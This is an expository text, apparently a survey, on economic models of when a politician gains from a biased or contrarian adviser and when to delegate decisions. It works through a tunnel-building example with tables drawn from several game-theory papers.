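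Evans and Reiche (2023), in *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, compare a contrarian expert, who is biased against what the politician would do without advice, with a conformist, who is biased in favour of it. Which is better depends on her initial expectations and on what kind of information the expert can get. Neither expert shares her views, so a result in favour of one does not mean that he is better than a like-minded expert.

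Part of the conflict is over what counts as a contrarian. Suppose again that the tunnel is worth 0.4 + *m* billion euros to the minister, where *m* is the unknown part and averages zero. An adviser's leaning is what he expects the tunnel to be worth by his own standards. If we measure bias from the minister's position, anybody with a leaning below 0.4 is a contrarian. That includes a moderate adviser at 0.2, who would also build if he knew nothing more, and an opponent at −0.4, who would not. The substantive disagreement is over how far below 0.4 the adviser's leaning should be, and when it should be above 0.4 instead.

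### An adviser who already knows the facts

Suppose the adviser knows *m* and says yes or no. The minister wants the tunnel when *m* is above −0.4. A conformist with a leaning of 0.6 says yes when *m* is above −0.6, so he lets her build bad tunnels when *m* is between −0.6 and −0.4. A contrarian with a leaning of 0.2 says yes only when *m* is above −0.2, so he makes her reject good tunnels when *m* is between −0.4 and −0.2. The two ranges are equally wide, and a mistake at a given distance from −0.4 is equally bad for her on either side. She should therefore prefer the adviser whose range contains fewer tunnels.

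The two advisers are equally good if all values of *m* from −1 to 1 are equally likely. Evans and Reiche find that when the politician's expectations are symmetric, the conformist is better if those expectations have a single peak and the contrarian is better if they have two. The table shows this for a density of 1 − |*m*|, which peaks in the middle, and a density of |*m*|, which peaks at both ends.

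| What the minister expects | Conformist wrong | Contrarian wrong | Her gain from the conformist's advice | Her gain from the contrarian's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 10% | 10% | 80 million | 80 million |
| Middling values most likely | 10% | 14% | 27 million | 21 million |
| Extreme values most likely | 10% | 6% | 133 million | 139 million |

If the minister's expectations have a single peak, the contrarian errs on fairly ordinary tunnels, which are common, while the conformist errs on unusually bad ones. A minister who has built many similar tunnels probably has expectations like these, with small surprises more common than large ones. Two peaks make sense if nearly everything depends on one event. For instance, if the neighbouring country may or may not build a connecting line, the tunnel will be either very busy or almost empty. The contrarian then does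 little harm, because he is wrong only about middling tunnels, which are rare.

For the contrarian to be the better adviser in this example, the minister's threshold must also lie in the dip between the peaks. If the peaks were at −0.3 and 0.3, many tunnels would fall in the range where the contrarian is wrong, and the conformist would be better again.

The same ranking holds, according to Evans and Reiche, if the expert has to look for information but can get fine detail with little effort. Both kinds of expert then learn nearly everything, so neither gains much by working harder. This explains how a conformist can be the better choice even though Dur and Swank's argument favours a moderate adviser. If research takes real effort, a small step towards the moderate adviser brings extra work in proportion to the size of the step. The difference between his mistakes and those of an equally distant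 conformist grows only with the cube of the step, so halving the step cuts that difference to an eighth. The shape of the minister's expectations should therefore determine which adviser is better only if research takes almost no effort, or if the available advisers are quite far from her.

### An adviser who can get only a rough answer

Sometimes only coarse information about *m* is available. A test drilling, for example, may show only whether the rock is sound. Evans and Reiche find that in such cases the contrarian acquires more information on average and is therefore the better adviser.

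To see why, suppose again that all values of *m* are equally likely, and that the one possible study shows only whether *m* is positive or negative. *m* averages 0.5 after a good result and −0.5 after a bad one. After a bad result, the tunnel would be worth −0.1 to the minister and −0.3 to the contrarian, so both would cancel it. The conformist would still expect it to be worth 0.1 and would build it. Because the study cannot change his recommendation, he does not carry it out.

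The contrarian has more reason to do the study than a like-minded adviser. Half the time, the study prevents a tunnel that he values at −0.3, so it is worth 0.15 to him, compared with 0.05 to a like-minded adviser. If the study takes effort worth 0.1 to the adviser, only the contrarian does it, and the minister gains 50 million euros on average.

His bias does her no harm here, because both of them want to build after a good result and cancel after a bad one. They would disagree only if the tunnel's expected worth fell between their thresholds. This study is too coarse ever to produce such an estimate, though a finer one sometimes would.

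The minister can still choose an adviser whose views are too far from hers. An adviser with leaning *a* values the study at 0.25 − |*a*|/2, as long as this is positive, so an undecided adviser values it most. Any adviser between −0.3 and 0.3 finds the study worth an effort of 0.1, and all of these advisers are equally good for her. An opponent at −0.4 would not do the study, because he is as committed to rejecting the tunnel as she is to building it.

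### An adviser who can prove what he finds

With hard information, the contrarian has another advantage. Evans and Reiche find that he has less reason than the conformist to hide unfavourable evidence. To see why, suppose in the tunnel example that an adviser who discovers *m* can prove it to the minister, and that she builds if he shows her nothing, as she would have done without him.

If the conformist discovers that *m* is −0.5, he still wants the tunnel but knows that she would cancel it if he told her, so he keeps quiet and she builds. If the contrarian discovers that *m* is −0.3, she wants the tunnel and he does not, but keeping quiet gains him nothing because she builds anyway. Whenever the contrarian's evidence would change her decision, he wants it changed, so he shows it to her.

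Hard information also changes which adviser works hardest. Suppose finding *m* with probability π takes effort worth π²/4, as in the example of Dur and Swank's model. All values of *m* are equally likely, and the adviser benefits from a discovery only if it stops a tunnel he does not want.

| Adviser | Leaning | Discoveries that he uses to stop the tunnel | Value of a search that succeeds, to him | Chance π that he finds *m* | Minister's gain |
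|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist | 0.6 | *m* below −0.6 | 0.04 | 8% | 6 million |
| Like-minded | 0.4 | *m* below −0.4 | 0.09 | 18% | 16 million |
| Mild contrarian | 0.2 | *m* below −0.4 | 0.15 | 30% | 27 million |
| Opponent | −0.4 | *m* below −0.4 | 0.33 | 66% | 59 million |

The last three advisers stop the same tunnels when they know the facts, and differ only in how much they want to stop them. The opponent gains 1.1 billion on average when he stops one, compared with 0.3 billion for the like-minded adviser, so he searches much harder and is worth nearly four times as much to the minister. This is what Dur and Swank meant when they wrote that with hard information the credibility of recommendations no longer matters.

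The same opponent would be useless to her if he could only say yes or no, because he would say no so often that she would ignore him and build anyway. Before a minister looks for an adviser who disagrees with her, she should therefore find out whether an adviser can support his conclusions with evidence her staff can check.

The opponent in the table differs from the minister only in what he wants. In Che and Kartik's model, such an adviser has no extra reason to investigate if the politician sees his findings, since he expects them to raise her spending as often as they lower it. The direction of the mismatch matters in the table because the minister must choose yes or no and already intends to build. Evidence can only change her decision to no, so the opponent can only gain from it, while the enthusiast could lose.

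The minister may draw conclusions from the adviser's silence. If she expected the mild contrarian's search to succeed more than five times in six, there would be a second equilibrium in which she cancels the tunnel whenever he shows her nothing. He would then hide any *m* between −0.4 and −0.2, and she would cancel some good tunnels. This cannot happen with the success rates in the table. It might happen with an adviser known for thorough research, in which case the minister could ask him to prove that his search failed, if he can.

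### An adviser who chooses what to study

So far the adviser has had one question to investigate. A real adviser often has to decide how to divide a fixed budget among several questions. Benkert, Matysková and Starkov (2025) analyse this choice in *Strategic Attribute Learning*. In their model, everybody sees the results, so the adviser can influence the politician only through what he chooses to study.

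Suppose the minister has to set one fare for the new line. Northerners and southerners each have a fare that would be best for them, but nobody knows what either fare is. Each person thinks the best fare overall is an average of the two, weighted by how much that person cares about each region. If the minister gives northerners a weight of 0.6 and a study raises her estimate of their best fare by 1 euro, she raises the actual fare by 60 cents.

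An adviser who gives northerners a weight of 0.4 would have raised it by only 40 cents. He thinks she overreacts, but her increase of 60 cents is still closer to what he wants than no change. If his weight were 0.25, he would want 25 cents, and no change would be closer, so he would rather nobody studied the northerners. In general, he avoids a subject altogether if she gives it at least twice the weight he does. He also avoids it if she gives it no weight, because she would not use the results.

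Benkert and colleagues show that the adviser divides his budget as if he were going to take the decision himself, but with adjusted weights. If her weight on a subject is *D* and his is *R*, the adjusted weight is the square root of

*D*(2*R* − *D*), which equals *R*² − (*R* − *D*)²,

or zero if this is negative. The second form shows that disagreement in either direction makes him care less about studying a subject. But he has a budget to spend, so a large disagreement over one subject usually moves his research to another. He stops working altogether only if she overreacts, or does not react, to everything he could study.

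A decision maker may learn more from a cautious adviser if his priorities also differ from hers. Suppose a minister's decision about how much to spend depends on traffic and building costs, and she gives each a weight of 1. One official shares her priorities but would respond to any news only 0.4 times as strongly. He thinks she overreacts to every study, so he commissions none. Another official gives traffic a weight of 0.7 and costs a weight of 0.1. He studies traffic, so she learns something. Benkert and colleagues prove that a lopsided adviser, like the second official, is at least as good as a balanced one, like the first, if he is, overall, no more than half as responsive to news as the decision maker. If he is more responsive than that, he is at best equally good.

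The paper applies this result to firms and suggests that analysts many layers below a manager should have more varied priorities. This assumes that people further down respond less to new information, an assumption the paper connects with a Gallup survey that found ordinary workers less engaged than managers. But low engagement could just as well mean that people work less, whatever their priorities. The mathematical result seems more useful for a politician choosing among cautious officials than as general advice on diversity.

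### Offsetting a politician's favouritism

Now suppose that the minister favours northerners because they vote for her. The two regions are otherwise alike. Before anyone does research, their best fares have the same average and a variance of 1. Each region's loss is the squared difference between the actual fare and the region's best fare. If the adviser spends a share *s* of the budget on one region, the variance there falls to 1/(1 + *s*).

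A minister with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would spend 80 per cent of the research budget studying northerners if she controlled it. The southerners would then suffer both because she would know little about their needs and because she would give little weight to what she did know. The table compares this with the outcome when somebody else decides what to study and she still sets the fare.

| Who controls the research | Share spent on northerners | Northerners' loss | Southerners' loss | Total loss | Loss by the minister's own weights |
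|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister, or a like-minded adviser | 80% | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.707 | 0.813 |
| An impartial adviser | 50% | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.680 | 0.827 |
| An adviser with a weight of 0.544 on southerners | 35% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.686 | 0.843 |

Benkert and colleagues prove that the impartial adviser minimises the total loss, whatever the minister's degree of favouritism. He thinks that she overreacts to news about northerners and underreacts to news about southerners. His own weights are one half, so *D*(2*R* − *D*) becomes *D*(1 − *D*), which is 0.24 for both regions. The two objections therefore cancel out, and he divides the budget equally. He would do the same if the minister favoured northerners much more strongly. But the minister still makes more use of what he finds out about northerners, so he reduces the inequality without removing it.

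To make the two groups' losses equal, the adviser has to lean slightly towards southerners. He then learns enough about them to make up for how little attention the minister pays to the results. This is less efficient than having an impartial adviser, because he spends money on facts she hardly uses. He increases the northerners' loss by 0.070 and reduces the southerners' loss by only 0.064. Advisers between these two trade off lower total loss against greater equality, and all of them do better on both than a minister who controls the research herself.

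As a minister becomes more biased, she at first needs a more biased adviser, and then a less biased one. If she gives northerners a weight of 0.6, the adviser who restores equality gives southerners 0.544, and if she gives northerners 0.7, he gives southerners 0.564. But at 0.8 his weight falls to 0.558, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.534.

A minister's favouritism changes what her adviser studies. Suppose the adviser's weight on southerners is fixed at 0.55. If the minister's own weight is 0.6, he spends 67 per cent of his research budget on southerners, slightly more than the 65 per cent that equality requires. If hers is 0.9, he dislikes her reaction to news about northerners so much that he spends the whole budget on southerners, although equality requires only 94 per cent. A very biased minister also uses so little of what he finds that there is less and less for further changes in his research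 to correct. Past a certain point, then, answering a rise in favouritism by appointing a stronger champion of the other region would overcorrect.

These figures depend on the minister learning nothing about one region from a study of the other. If she did learn something, the rule with the adjusted weights would generally fail, though Benkert and colleagues argue that its main lessons still hold when the link between the regions is weak. In the model, the minister also cannot do her own research. A real minister who disliked the impartial adviser's priorities could order another study of northerners, and much of the benefit would disappear.

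### What suits the politician and what suits the public

The minister would be unlikely to appoint either of these advisers, as the last column of the table shows. The like-minded adviser gives her the smallest loss by her own weights, and the one who restores equality gives her the largest. The research budget is fixed, so a mismatched adviser does no extra work to make up for the mismatch. If the public wants such an adviser, somebody else has to appoint him, or a law has to specify what he must study.

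Dur and Swank notice the same problem in their own setting, where they assume the politician cares only about results. They concede that if elections work badly, the best adviser for her may not be the best one for the electorate. An adviser who seems contrarian to her may simply agree with the voters.

Voters are sometimes better off, however, with an adviser whose views lie between theirs and the minister's, because she may ignore one who shares theirs. Suppose that the tunnel is worth 0.4 + *m* to her but only *m* − 0.3 to voters, and that the adviser knows *m* and can say only yes or no. An adviser who shared the voters' standard would say no whenever *m* was below 0.3. The minister would ignore him and build every time, and voters would lose 0.3 billion on average. An adviser who agreed with her would stop the worst tunnels, and voters would break even on average. Voters do best with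 an adviser who says no whenever *m* is below a cutoff just under 0.2. The minister is barely willing to follow him, and voters gain about 0.12 billion on average. She gains almost nothing from his advice, so she has little reason to hire him.

Hard information brings the minister's and the voters' interests closer together. The opponent who searches hardest for proof that a tunnel is a bad project helps the minister avoid spending that is wasteful by her own standards and even more wasteful by the voters'. He cannot get her to cancel a tunnel that she would want if she knew the facts, so voters who dislike the project for other reasons still have to persuade or replace her.

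Whom the politician can hire also depends on who wants the job. Dur and Swank show that if she could hire a paid consultant instead, an adviser who agreed with her exactly would not give up his usual work to advise her, because the consultant would recommend the same thing. People whose views are further from hers have more to gain from the post, since they can steer the decision towards what they want. The option of hiring a consultant can therefore leave her with a more extreme political adviser than she would have chosen.

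### Which adviser suits which conditions

The table takes the politician's point of view except in its last row.

| Assumption | Best adviser | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| He already knows the facts or can learn them in detail almost for free | Like-minded. If she has to choose between two mismatched advisers, a conformist when her expectations have one peak and a contrarian when they have two | Evans and Reiche for the choice between the two |
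| He has to work for soft information | On her side, but less committed than she is | Dur and Swank; Ilinov and colleagues |
| He can get only coarse information | A contrarian, though not one firmly set against the project | Evans and Reiche |
| He can prove what he finds | A contrarian, perhaps an outright opponent | Evans and Reiche; Dur and Swank |
| He divides a fixed research budget among several subjects | Like-minded, or a lopsided adviser if all the candidates are much less responsive to news than she is | Benkert and colleagues |
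| She favours one group, and somebody else appoints the adviser for the public's benefit | Impartial for the highest total welfare, slightly partial to the other group for equality | Benkert and colleagues |

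## Who should take the final decision when the adviser is biased

In most of the examples so far, the minister makes the final decision, even when she follows the adviser's recommendation. She could instead let the adviser build whichever tunnel he thinks best. She would then lose control over how he uses his information, but he might work harder to get it. Whether she should hire an adviser whose views differ from hers depends on which effect is larger, and on whether she can rule out some of his choices in advance.

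### Authority as a reason to investigate

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A minister with formal authority can always overrule her adviser. But if she knows nothing about the schemes on offer, she does best to sign whatever he recommends, so he has the real authority.

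In their model, the principal and the agent choose among several schemes that look identical until somebody studies them. Both can investigate, and each learns either everything or nothing. Some schemes would be disastrous, so if neither learns anything, they do nothing.

Suppose the minister's favourite scheme is worth 100 million euros to her and the adviser's favourite is worth 80 million to her. The adviser cares more about the difference between the two schemes, because her favourite is worth only 20 per cent as much to him as his own. She has a 50 per cent chance of finding out about the schemes by herself. To have a probability *e* of finding out about them, he must make an effort that is as bad for him as losing a fraction *e*²/2 of the value he puts on his favourite.

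If she keeps the decision, his research matters only in the half of cases where she has found nothing, so he works until *e* is 0.5 and she expects 70 million. If he decides, he gets his favourite whenever his research succeeds. If it fails, there is a 50 per cent chance that she will suggest hers, and that chance is worth 0.1 to him on average. He therefore works until *e* is 0.9, and she expects 77 million. Losing control costs her 5 million at his old level of effort, but his extra effort brings her 12 million.

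Delegation stops being worthwhile if the adviser does not mind being overruled. If her favourite were worth 80 per cent as much to him as his own, he would raise *e* only to 0.6 when he had authority, and she would expect 68 million. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the more an agent can trust the principal to choose something he likes, the more reason she has to keep the decision. The ideal person to delegate to is an adviser whose favourite scheme she would quite like but who would hate hers.

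A minister who keeps the decision can do better by knowing less. If her own chance of finding out fell from 50 to 20 per cent, the adviser would expect her to overrule him less often and would raise *e* to 0.8. She would then expect 71.2 million instead of 70 million.

Who has the final say also affects what the adviser tells the politician. Suppose he has early information that would make her investigation easier. If he has the final say, he shares it, because her investigation matters only when he has found nothing himself, and then it can only help him. If she has the final say, he shares it only when the value he gets from her favourite, as a fraction of the value he gets from his own, is greater than his chance of success. In the first example the fraction is 0.2 and his chance is 0.5, so he does not share the information.

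### Why authority can make an adviser complacent

Aghion and Tirole's result depends on their assumption that if nobody learns anything, nothing gets built, whoever is in charge. But once a minister has decided to have a tunnel, someone must choose its size even without a traffic study, and an adviser with authority would then choose the size he already favours. Che and Kartik show that this can make him work less, because he no longer has to persuade anybody.

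In the earlier example, the adviser guesses 5.5 billion and the minister guesses 5 billion. Suppose that both see any finding. The adviser expects the minister to be wrong by 0.5 billion without a finding and by 0.25 billion with one. If he decides instead, he avoids these errors, which reduces his squared losses by 0.25 without a finding but by only 0.0625 with one. A finding is therefore worth 0.1875 less to him than when she decides, and this difference is the value of persuading her.

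The table repeats this calculation for other advisers, with the same cost of effort. The minister's expected loss would be 1 if she had no adviser.

| Adviser | Effort *p* if she decides | Effort *p* if he decides | Her loss if she decides | Her loss if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Expects 0.5 more than she does | 0.344 | 0.250 | 0.828 | 1.078 |
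| Wants 0.5 more than she does | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 1.125 |
| Sceptic: wants 0.5 more, expects 0.5 less | 0.219 | 0.250 | 0.891 | 0.891 |

The adviser with a different opinion is the most useful of the four advisers when the minister decides, but he is worse than no adviser when he makes the decision himself. An adviser who differs only in preference works equally hard whoever decides, because the minister would overrule him by the same amount whether or not he found anything. She therefore gains nothing from giving him authority, and she loses control.

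In general, giving an adviser authority makes him work harder if being overruled would hurt him more when there is evidence than when there is none. This condition always holds in Aghion and Tirole's model, because the principal never overrules anyone without evidence. It also holds for the sceptic in the table, who agrees with the minister's plan until a study comes in and then wants a bigger tunnel than she does. In this example, his extra effort exactly makes up for her loss of control. An adviser who differs from the minister only in opinion works less hard when he has authority, because evidence brings their views closer together.

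Che and Kartik also consider a politician who can investigate for herself. If she delegates to an adviser with a different opinion, she works harder because she now has to persuade the adviser, but she is always worse off than if she had kept the decision. When findings are private, it is harder to say whether delegating to a given adviser is worse. If she can choose whom to hire, the best person to delegate to is someone like-minded, but she does better still by keeping the decision and hiring somebody whose opinion differs slightly from hers.

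Aghion and Tirole had noticed a version of this problem. Suppose the adviser in their model knows about a certain scheme without doing any research. It is worth 60 per cent as much to him as his favourite, but the minister would lose money on it. If he has authority, he can always fall back on this scheme, so he works only until *e* is 0.4, less than when she decides. They say she should rule the scheme out in advance, which brings *e* back to 0.9. Che and Kartik leave such partial delegation aside and compare only full delegation with none.

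### Forbidding the compromise

Banning some options can be useful even if the adviser agrees with the politician about everything. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, studies an agent who has the same preferences and beliefs as the principal but bears the effort of research himself. The principal can make the agent work harder by banning the option that is best for someone who knows nothing, which is usually a compromise.

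Szalay's introductory example applies easily to the tunnel. Traffic will be light with probability 3/8, medium with probability 1/4 and heavy with probability 3/8. The right decision is no tunnel if traffic is light, a small tunnel if it is medium and a full tunnel if it is heavy. The minister and the adviser each lose 4 if the decision is one step away from the right one, and 16 if it is two steps away.

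If the adviser knows nothing, he builds the small tunnel and expects to lose 3. Research would reduce this loss to zero, so he does it only if the effort is less than 3 on the same scale. If the minister forbids the small tunnel, an adviser who does no research has to gamble on one of the extremes and expects to lose 7. With research he is wrong only when traffic is medium and expects to lose 1, so research is now worth 6 to him instead of 3.

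If the effort adds 3.5 to his loss, under the ban he does research that he would otherwise skip. The minister's expected loss falls from 3 to 1. His rises from 3 to 4.5, with 1 from wrong decisions and 3.5 from the effort. She could compensate him for the extra 1.5 and still gain. If the effort added more than 4, compensating him would take more than the research was worth to her.

The ban works because an uninformed adviser would always choose the compromise, while an informed one would choose it only occasionally. According to Szalay, the ban is most useful with an adviser who cares moderately about the decision. One who cares a great deal would do the research anyway, and one who hardly cares would need a restriction so severe that it would do more harm than good.

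### Why a slight bias makes the ban cheaper

Banning what the adviser would choose in ignorance also hurts the politician. If a like-minded adviser investigates and finds nothing, he has to choose something that she dislikes as much as he does. Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from Bias*, show that she can reduce this harm by hiring somebody slightly biased, because she can then ban his uninformed choice without banning her own.

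In the model, the politician first announces which decisions she will permit. The adviser then chooses how hard to investigate, and learns either the exact truth or nothing. She sees neither his effort nor his result, and he makes whichever permitted decision he likes. The tunnel example from the discussion of cheap talk is the uniform, quadratic, constant-bias case. Losses again run from 0 to 1, and *b* is again the adviser's bias.

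Suppose that *b* is 0.03, or 300 million euros. If the adviser already knew the right size, the politician would only need to cap the size he could choose, and the best cap is 9.7 billion. It would constrain him only when the right size was above 9.4 billion. The right size averages 9.7 billion in those cases, so he would build exactly the size that was her best guess.

Ball and Gao find that the politician should change these rules in two ways when the adviser has to investigate. She should raise the cap a little, because he gains more from learning that a large tunnel is right if he can build it. She should also forbid a range of sizes around 5.3 billion, the size he would choose if he knew nothing.

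The table uses one of their cost functions, under which the adviser learns nothing with probability exp(−*x*/0.07), where *x* is how much knowing the truth would reduce his expected loss.

| Adviser and rules | Forbidden range | Chance he learns the truth | What he builds if he learns nothing | Minister's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, no restrictions | none | 69.6% | 5.0 billion | 0.02534 |
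| Unbiased, best gap | 4.3 to 5.7 billion | 71.6% | 4.3 billion | 0.02526 |
| Biased by 0.3 billion, no restrictions | none | 69.6% | 5.3 billion | 0.02624 |
| Biased by 0.3 billion, best gap and cap | 4.1 to 6.5 billion, and above 9.9 | 74.8% | 4.1 billion | 0.02453 |

The unbiased adviser's permitted decisions have a gap from 4.3 to 5.7 billion. If the politician replaces him with the biased adviser and moves the whole set of permitted decisions up by 0.3 billion, the gap runs from 4.6 to 6 billion. Relative to what he wants, the new adviser has the same choices as the old one, so he works just as hard.

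If he learns nothing, he is indifferent between 4.6 and 6 billion, and Ball and Gao assume that he then picks the one the minister prefers. She could ensure this by forbidding slightly more at the upper end. He chooses 4.6 billion, which is 0.4 billion from the 5 billion she would choose without information, whereas the unbiased adviser missed it by 0.7 billion. Her loss therefore falls by 0.07² − 0.04², or 0.0033, in the 28.4 per cent of cases where he learns nothing.

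If he learns the truth, he builds for 0.3 billion more than the unbiased adviser would have done. The errors that the gap causes upwards and downwards cancel out on average, so this adds 0.03², or 0.0009, to her loss in the other 71.6 per cent of cases. On balance she gains about 0.0003. In general, if the gap extends a distance *r* on each side and the adviser learns the truth with probability *e*, her gain from this shift is

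*b* × (2*r*(1 − *e*) − *b*).

This is positive for any bias smaller than 2*r*(1 − *e*). The gap now hurts her less, so she can also widen it. Widening it makes the adviser work harder and brings her total gain to about 0.0007.

Because of the bias, the minister and the adviser prefer different decisions when they know nothing, so she can punish his ignorance without punishing herself as much. The bias does not itself make him more curious, so it helps only if she would want a gap even for an unbiased adviser. Ball and Gao take the condition for this from Szalay. When the adviser is unbiased and free to choose, a rise of 1 per cent in the value of knowing the truth must cut his chance of failure by more than 1 per cent. In the example, his chance of failure falls by 1.19 per cent. The condition would fail if research were harder, with the 0.07 in the cost function raised above about 0.083.

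The gain is small. The minister's expected loss falls by about 3 per cent compared with the best she could do with an unbiased adviser, and her typical miss falls from 1.59 to 1.57 billion. An adviser whose bias is above about 0.6 billion is worse for her than an unbiased one. Ball and Gao calculate that the best bias is never more than about 0.045, or 450 million euros on a scheme of 10 billion, whatever the level of research costs in this family of cost functions. An adviser who shares her party but likes slightly larger projects might have a bias this small, but an outright opponent would not.

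As the adviser's bias grows much larger, the permitted range above the gap shrinks to a single size. Eventually the minister does best to forbid everything above a cap that lies between the size she would choose without research and the size he would. In some cases where research is very costly, she should allow one tunnel so large that both of them would think it too large whatever the traffic. The adviser would choose it only if he learned that the right size was very large, so permitting it gives him another reason to find out.

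### Can she keep the ban in place?

These rules require the politician to forbid decisions that both sides may later want. Suppose the biased adviser discovers that the right tunnel costs 5 billion. He has to build for 4.1 or 6.5 billion, although both of them would prefer 5. If he finds nothing, he builds for 4.1 billion, though both would again prefer 5. Once he has finished his research, the ban has served its purpose and neither of them has any reason to keep it.

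If the adviser expects the minister to lift the ban, he works as though it did not exist. In the example, his chance of learning the truth falls back to 69.6 per cent and her loss rises to 0.02624, so she would have done better with an unbiased adviser than with a slightly biased one.

Szalay states that the argument applies only where the principal cannot reconsider. The suggested cases include courts, because nobody can rewrite the law for each trial, and firms bound to a rule by habit or reputation. A judge who sits without a jury has to convict or acquit, and some competition authorities have to rule a merger either harmful or not. The judge is an imperfect example, since a judge who is unsure is legally required to acquit, which gives an idle judge a fairly safe choice.

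A minister deciding on a single tunnel is in a weaker position. She might get a law passed that requires a yes or a no to the full scheme, or announce publicly that she will not accept a half-size tunnel. But her colleagues will often press for the compromise, and she may well have the power to change her mind. Her commitment is more believable if she decides on many projects and each exception would weaken the rule for the next. Szalay finds that when the agent responds to money, it is best to penalise the compromise instead of forbidding it, but ministers rarely have that option.

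The politician could also delegate the decision but keep the right to step in later. In Aghion and Tirole's version, she lets the agent start a project and can still stop it. Stopping it has serious drawbacks for her, so she does it only when a great deal is at stake. He has more reason to investigate than if he needed her approval beforehand, though less than if she could never intervene.

Keeping the right to take over from the adviser at any moment can backfire. *Delegation of learning from multiple sources of information* (Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova, 2025) models an expert who investigates over time while the principal watches. One source can prove that the tunnel will cover its costs, and the other that it won't. Research is free, but the expert and the principal both dislike delay. Under the conditions studied, an expert left to himself looks for evidence against whatever he currently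 thinks more likely. If the principal can take over at any moment, she avoids long delays, but an expert who expects an interruption may turn to the source that is less useful to her.

When the politician's and the expert's preferences are far apart, the expert uses the same source of information whether or not the politician can take the decision back, so keeping that right can only help the politician. When their preferences are close, she sometimes does better to give up the right completely, depending on how likely each outcome seems at the start. A minister whose adviser has only a slight bias should therefore think carefully before keeping the right to take the decision back.

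### Making him work by threatening to ignore him

A politician who can't make binding commitments can keep the final decision and ignore an adviser who does too little research. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani show that the prospect of being ignored may lead a biased expert to do more research than he otherwise would.

For example, suppose the right size of the tunnel, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the share of haulage firms that would use it. The adviser can interview firms chosen at random, and each interview takes effort worth 0.01 to him. The minister can count the interviews but cannot check the answers. After *n* honest interviews, her expected loss is 1/(6(*n* + 2)), and the adviser's is larger by the square of his bias.

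If the minister always listened to the adviser, he would do two interviews. The second reduces his loss by 0.014, which is worth the effort, but a third would reduce it by only 0.008, which is not. If she ignores him unless he does six, his total loss, including effort but not the constant loss from his bias, is 0.081 if he does six and 0.083 if he does none. He therefore does all six, and the minister's expected loss is 0.021. If she did the interviews herself, with the same effort for each, she would stop after two and her expected loss would be 0.042.

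She does better with this arrangement than by delegating. If the adviser had authority and a bias of 0.05, he would do two interviews and then build too large a tunnel, and her expected loss would be 0.044. Dessein argued for delegating to a moderately biased adviser, but he assumed that the adviser already knew the facts. His argument can fail when the adviser has to find them out.

The adviser still reports honestly only if his bias is small. After six interviews, the minister's possible estimates are 0.125 apart, so his bias can be at most half of that, about 0.06. With a larger bias, he would invent an extra favourable answer.

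It is less clear whether the adviser should believe the politician's threat to ignore him. If he did only two interviews and offered to report them honestly, she would want to listen. But once she expects empty talk, ignoring him does not go against her own interest, as in the babbling equilibrium of cheap talk. Szalay's ban, by contrast, does require her to act against her interest. The threat still requires both of them to settle on a bad way of communicating when a better one is available. This is easier to imagine with a biased adviser than with a like-minded one, who could point out that he has no reason to mislead her.

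### When advice and delegation give the same result

For some questions, it makes no difference who decides. Ilinov and colleagues show that in their model, where one option is right and all the others are equally wrong, a politician who only takes advice can do as well as one who delegates. She should hire the same adviser in both cases, and she will always want to follow his advice.

Their earlier example shows why. The minister is 80 per cent sure that the tunnel will pay its way, and her best adviser starts at 67 per cent. By the time he recommends against it, he is 90 per cent sure that it won't. His odds have moved from 2 to 1 in favour to 9 to 1 against, so his evidence must be 18 times as likely if the tunnel is bad as if it is good. Applied to her odds of 4 to 1 in favour, the same evidence lowers her estimate to 18 per cent. She is still less pessimistic than he is, but she cancels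 the tunnel.

If the minister keeps the decision, she and the adviser may fall into the babbling equilibrium, in which he does no research. Delegating the decision to him has the practical advantage of ruling this out. However, Ilinov and colleagues note that advice might also allow arrangements that are better for her than delegation, as in the work of Argenziano and colleagues, though they do not establish whether any exist in their own model.

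Forbidding options does not help the minister in this setting, because there is no compromise to forbid. An uninformed adviser would choose the option most likely to be right. If she thinks the full tunnel has a 76 per cent chance of being best, banning it might make a like-minded adviser compare the remaining options more carefully, but he could be right at most 24 per cent of the time.

The equivalence no longer holds once she can adjust his recommendation. If she has to choose the tunnel's size, and small errors do less harm than large ones, the difference between his 10 per cent and her 18 per cent would lead her to build a tunnel of a slightly different size from the one he proposed. He would expect this and change both his research and his report, so it would again matter who had the final say.

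## Loyalty against competence, and one adviser against two

So far, all the candidates have been equally able, and the minister has hired only one. In practice, the person closest to her views may be an old campaign colleague who knows little about tunnels, while the department's best engineer has wanted a bigger tunnel for years. She then has to choose between loyalty and competence, or listen to both people.

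### How a second adviser can spoil the first one's honesty

Migrow and colleagues study a leader who can consult an ally, an expert, both or neither. The expert is better informed but more biased. To apply their model to the tunnel, suppose again that the right size, on a scale from 0 to 10 billion euros, depends on the share of haulage firms that would use it. The minister has asked one firm herself and the expert has asked another. The ally has asked a third, but he misunderstands the answer one time in ten. The advisers' reports are soft information.

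Suppose first that she consults only the expert, who wants to spend 1.2 billion more than she does. With two answers, she spends 2.5 billion if both firms say no, 5 billion if one says yes, and 7.5 billion if both do. If the expert's firm said no and he reports a yes, he raises her spending by 2.5 billion, which is 1.3 billion more than the increase he wants. If he tells the truth, she spends 1.2 billion less than he wants, so he does slightly better by being honest.

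Now suppose she also consults the ally. Each answer counts for less because she has three of them, so the same lie raises her spending by only 2.1 or 2.3 billion. She would then spend 0.9 or 1.1 billion more than the expert wants, which he prefers to her spending 1.2 billion too little. So he would lie, and she ignores him because she knows this.

The table gives her expected loss on the usual scale from 0 to 1 and the largest bias at which each adviser stays honest.

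| Whom she consults | Her expected loss | Ally honest up to | Expert honest up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.056 | | |
| The ally | 0.047 | 0.96 billion | |
| The expert | 0.042 | | 1.25 billion |
| Both | 0.037 | 0.75 billion | 1.10 billion |

Suppose the ally's bias is 0.5 billion and consulting people takes little time or money. If the expert's bias is below 1.10 billion, the minister should listen to both. Between 1.10 and 1.25 billion, either adviser will report honestly only if she consults him alone, so she should keep the expert, who knows more, and drop the ally, even though the ally's views are closer to hers. Above 1.25 billion, the expert would lie even if she consulted nobody else, so she should replace him with the ally.

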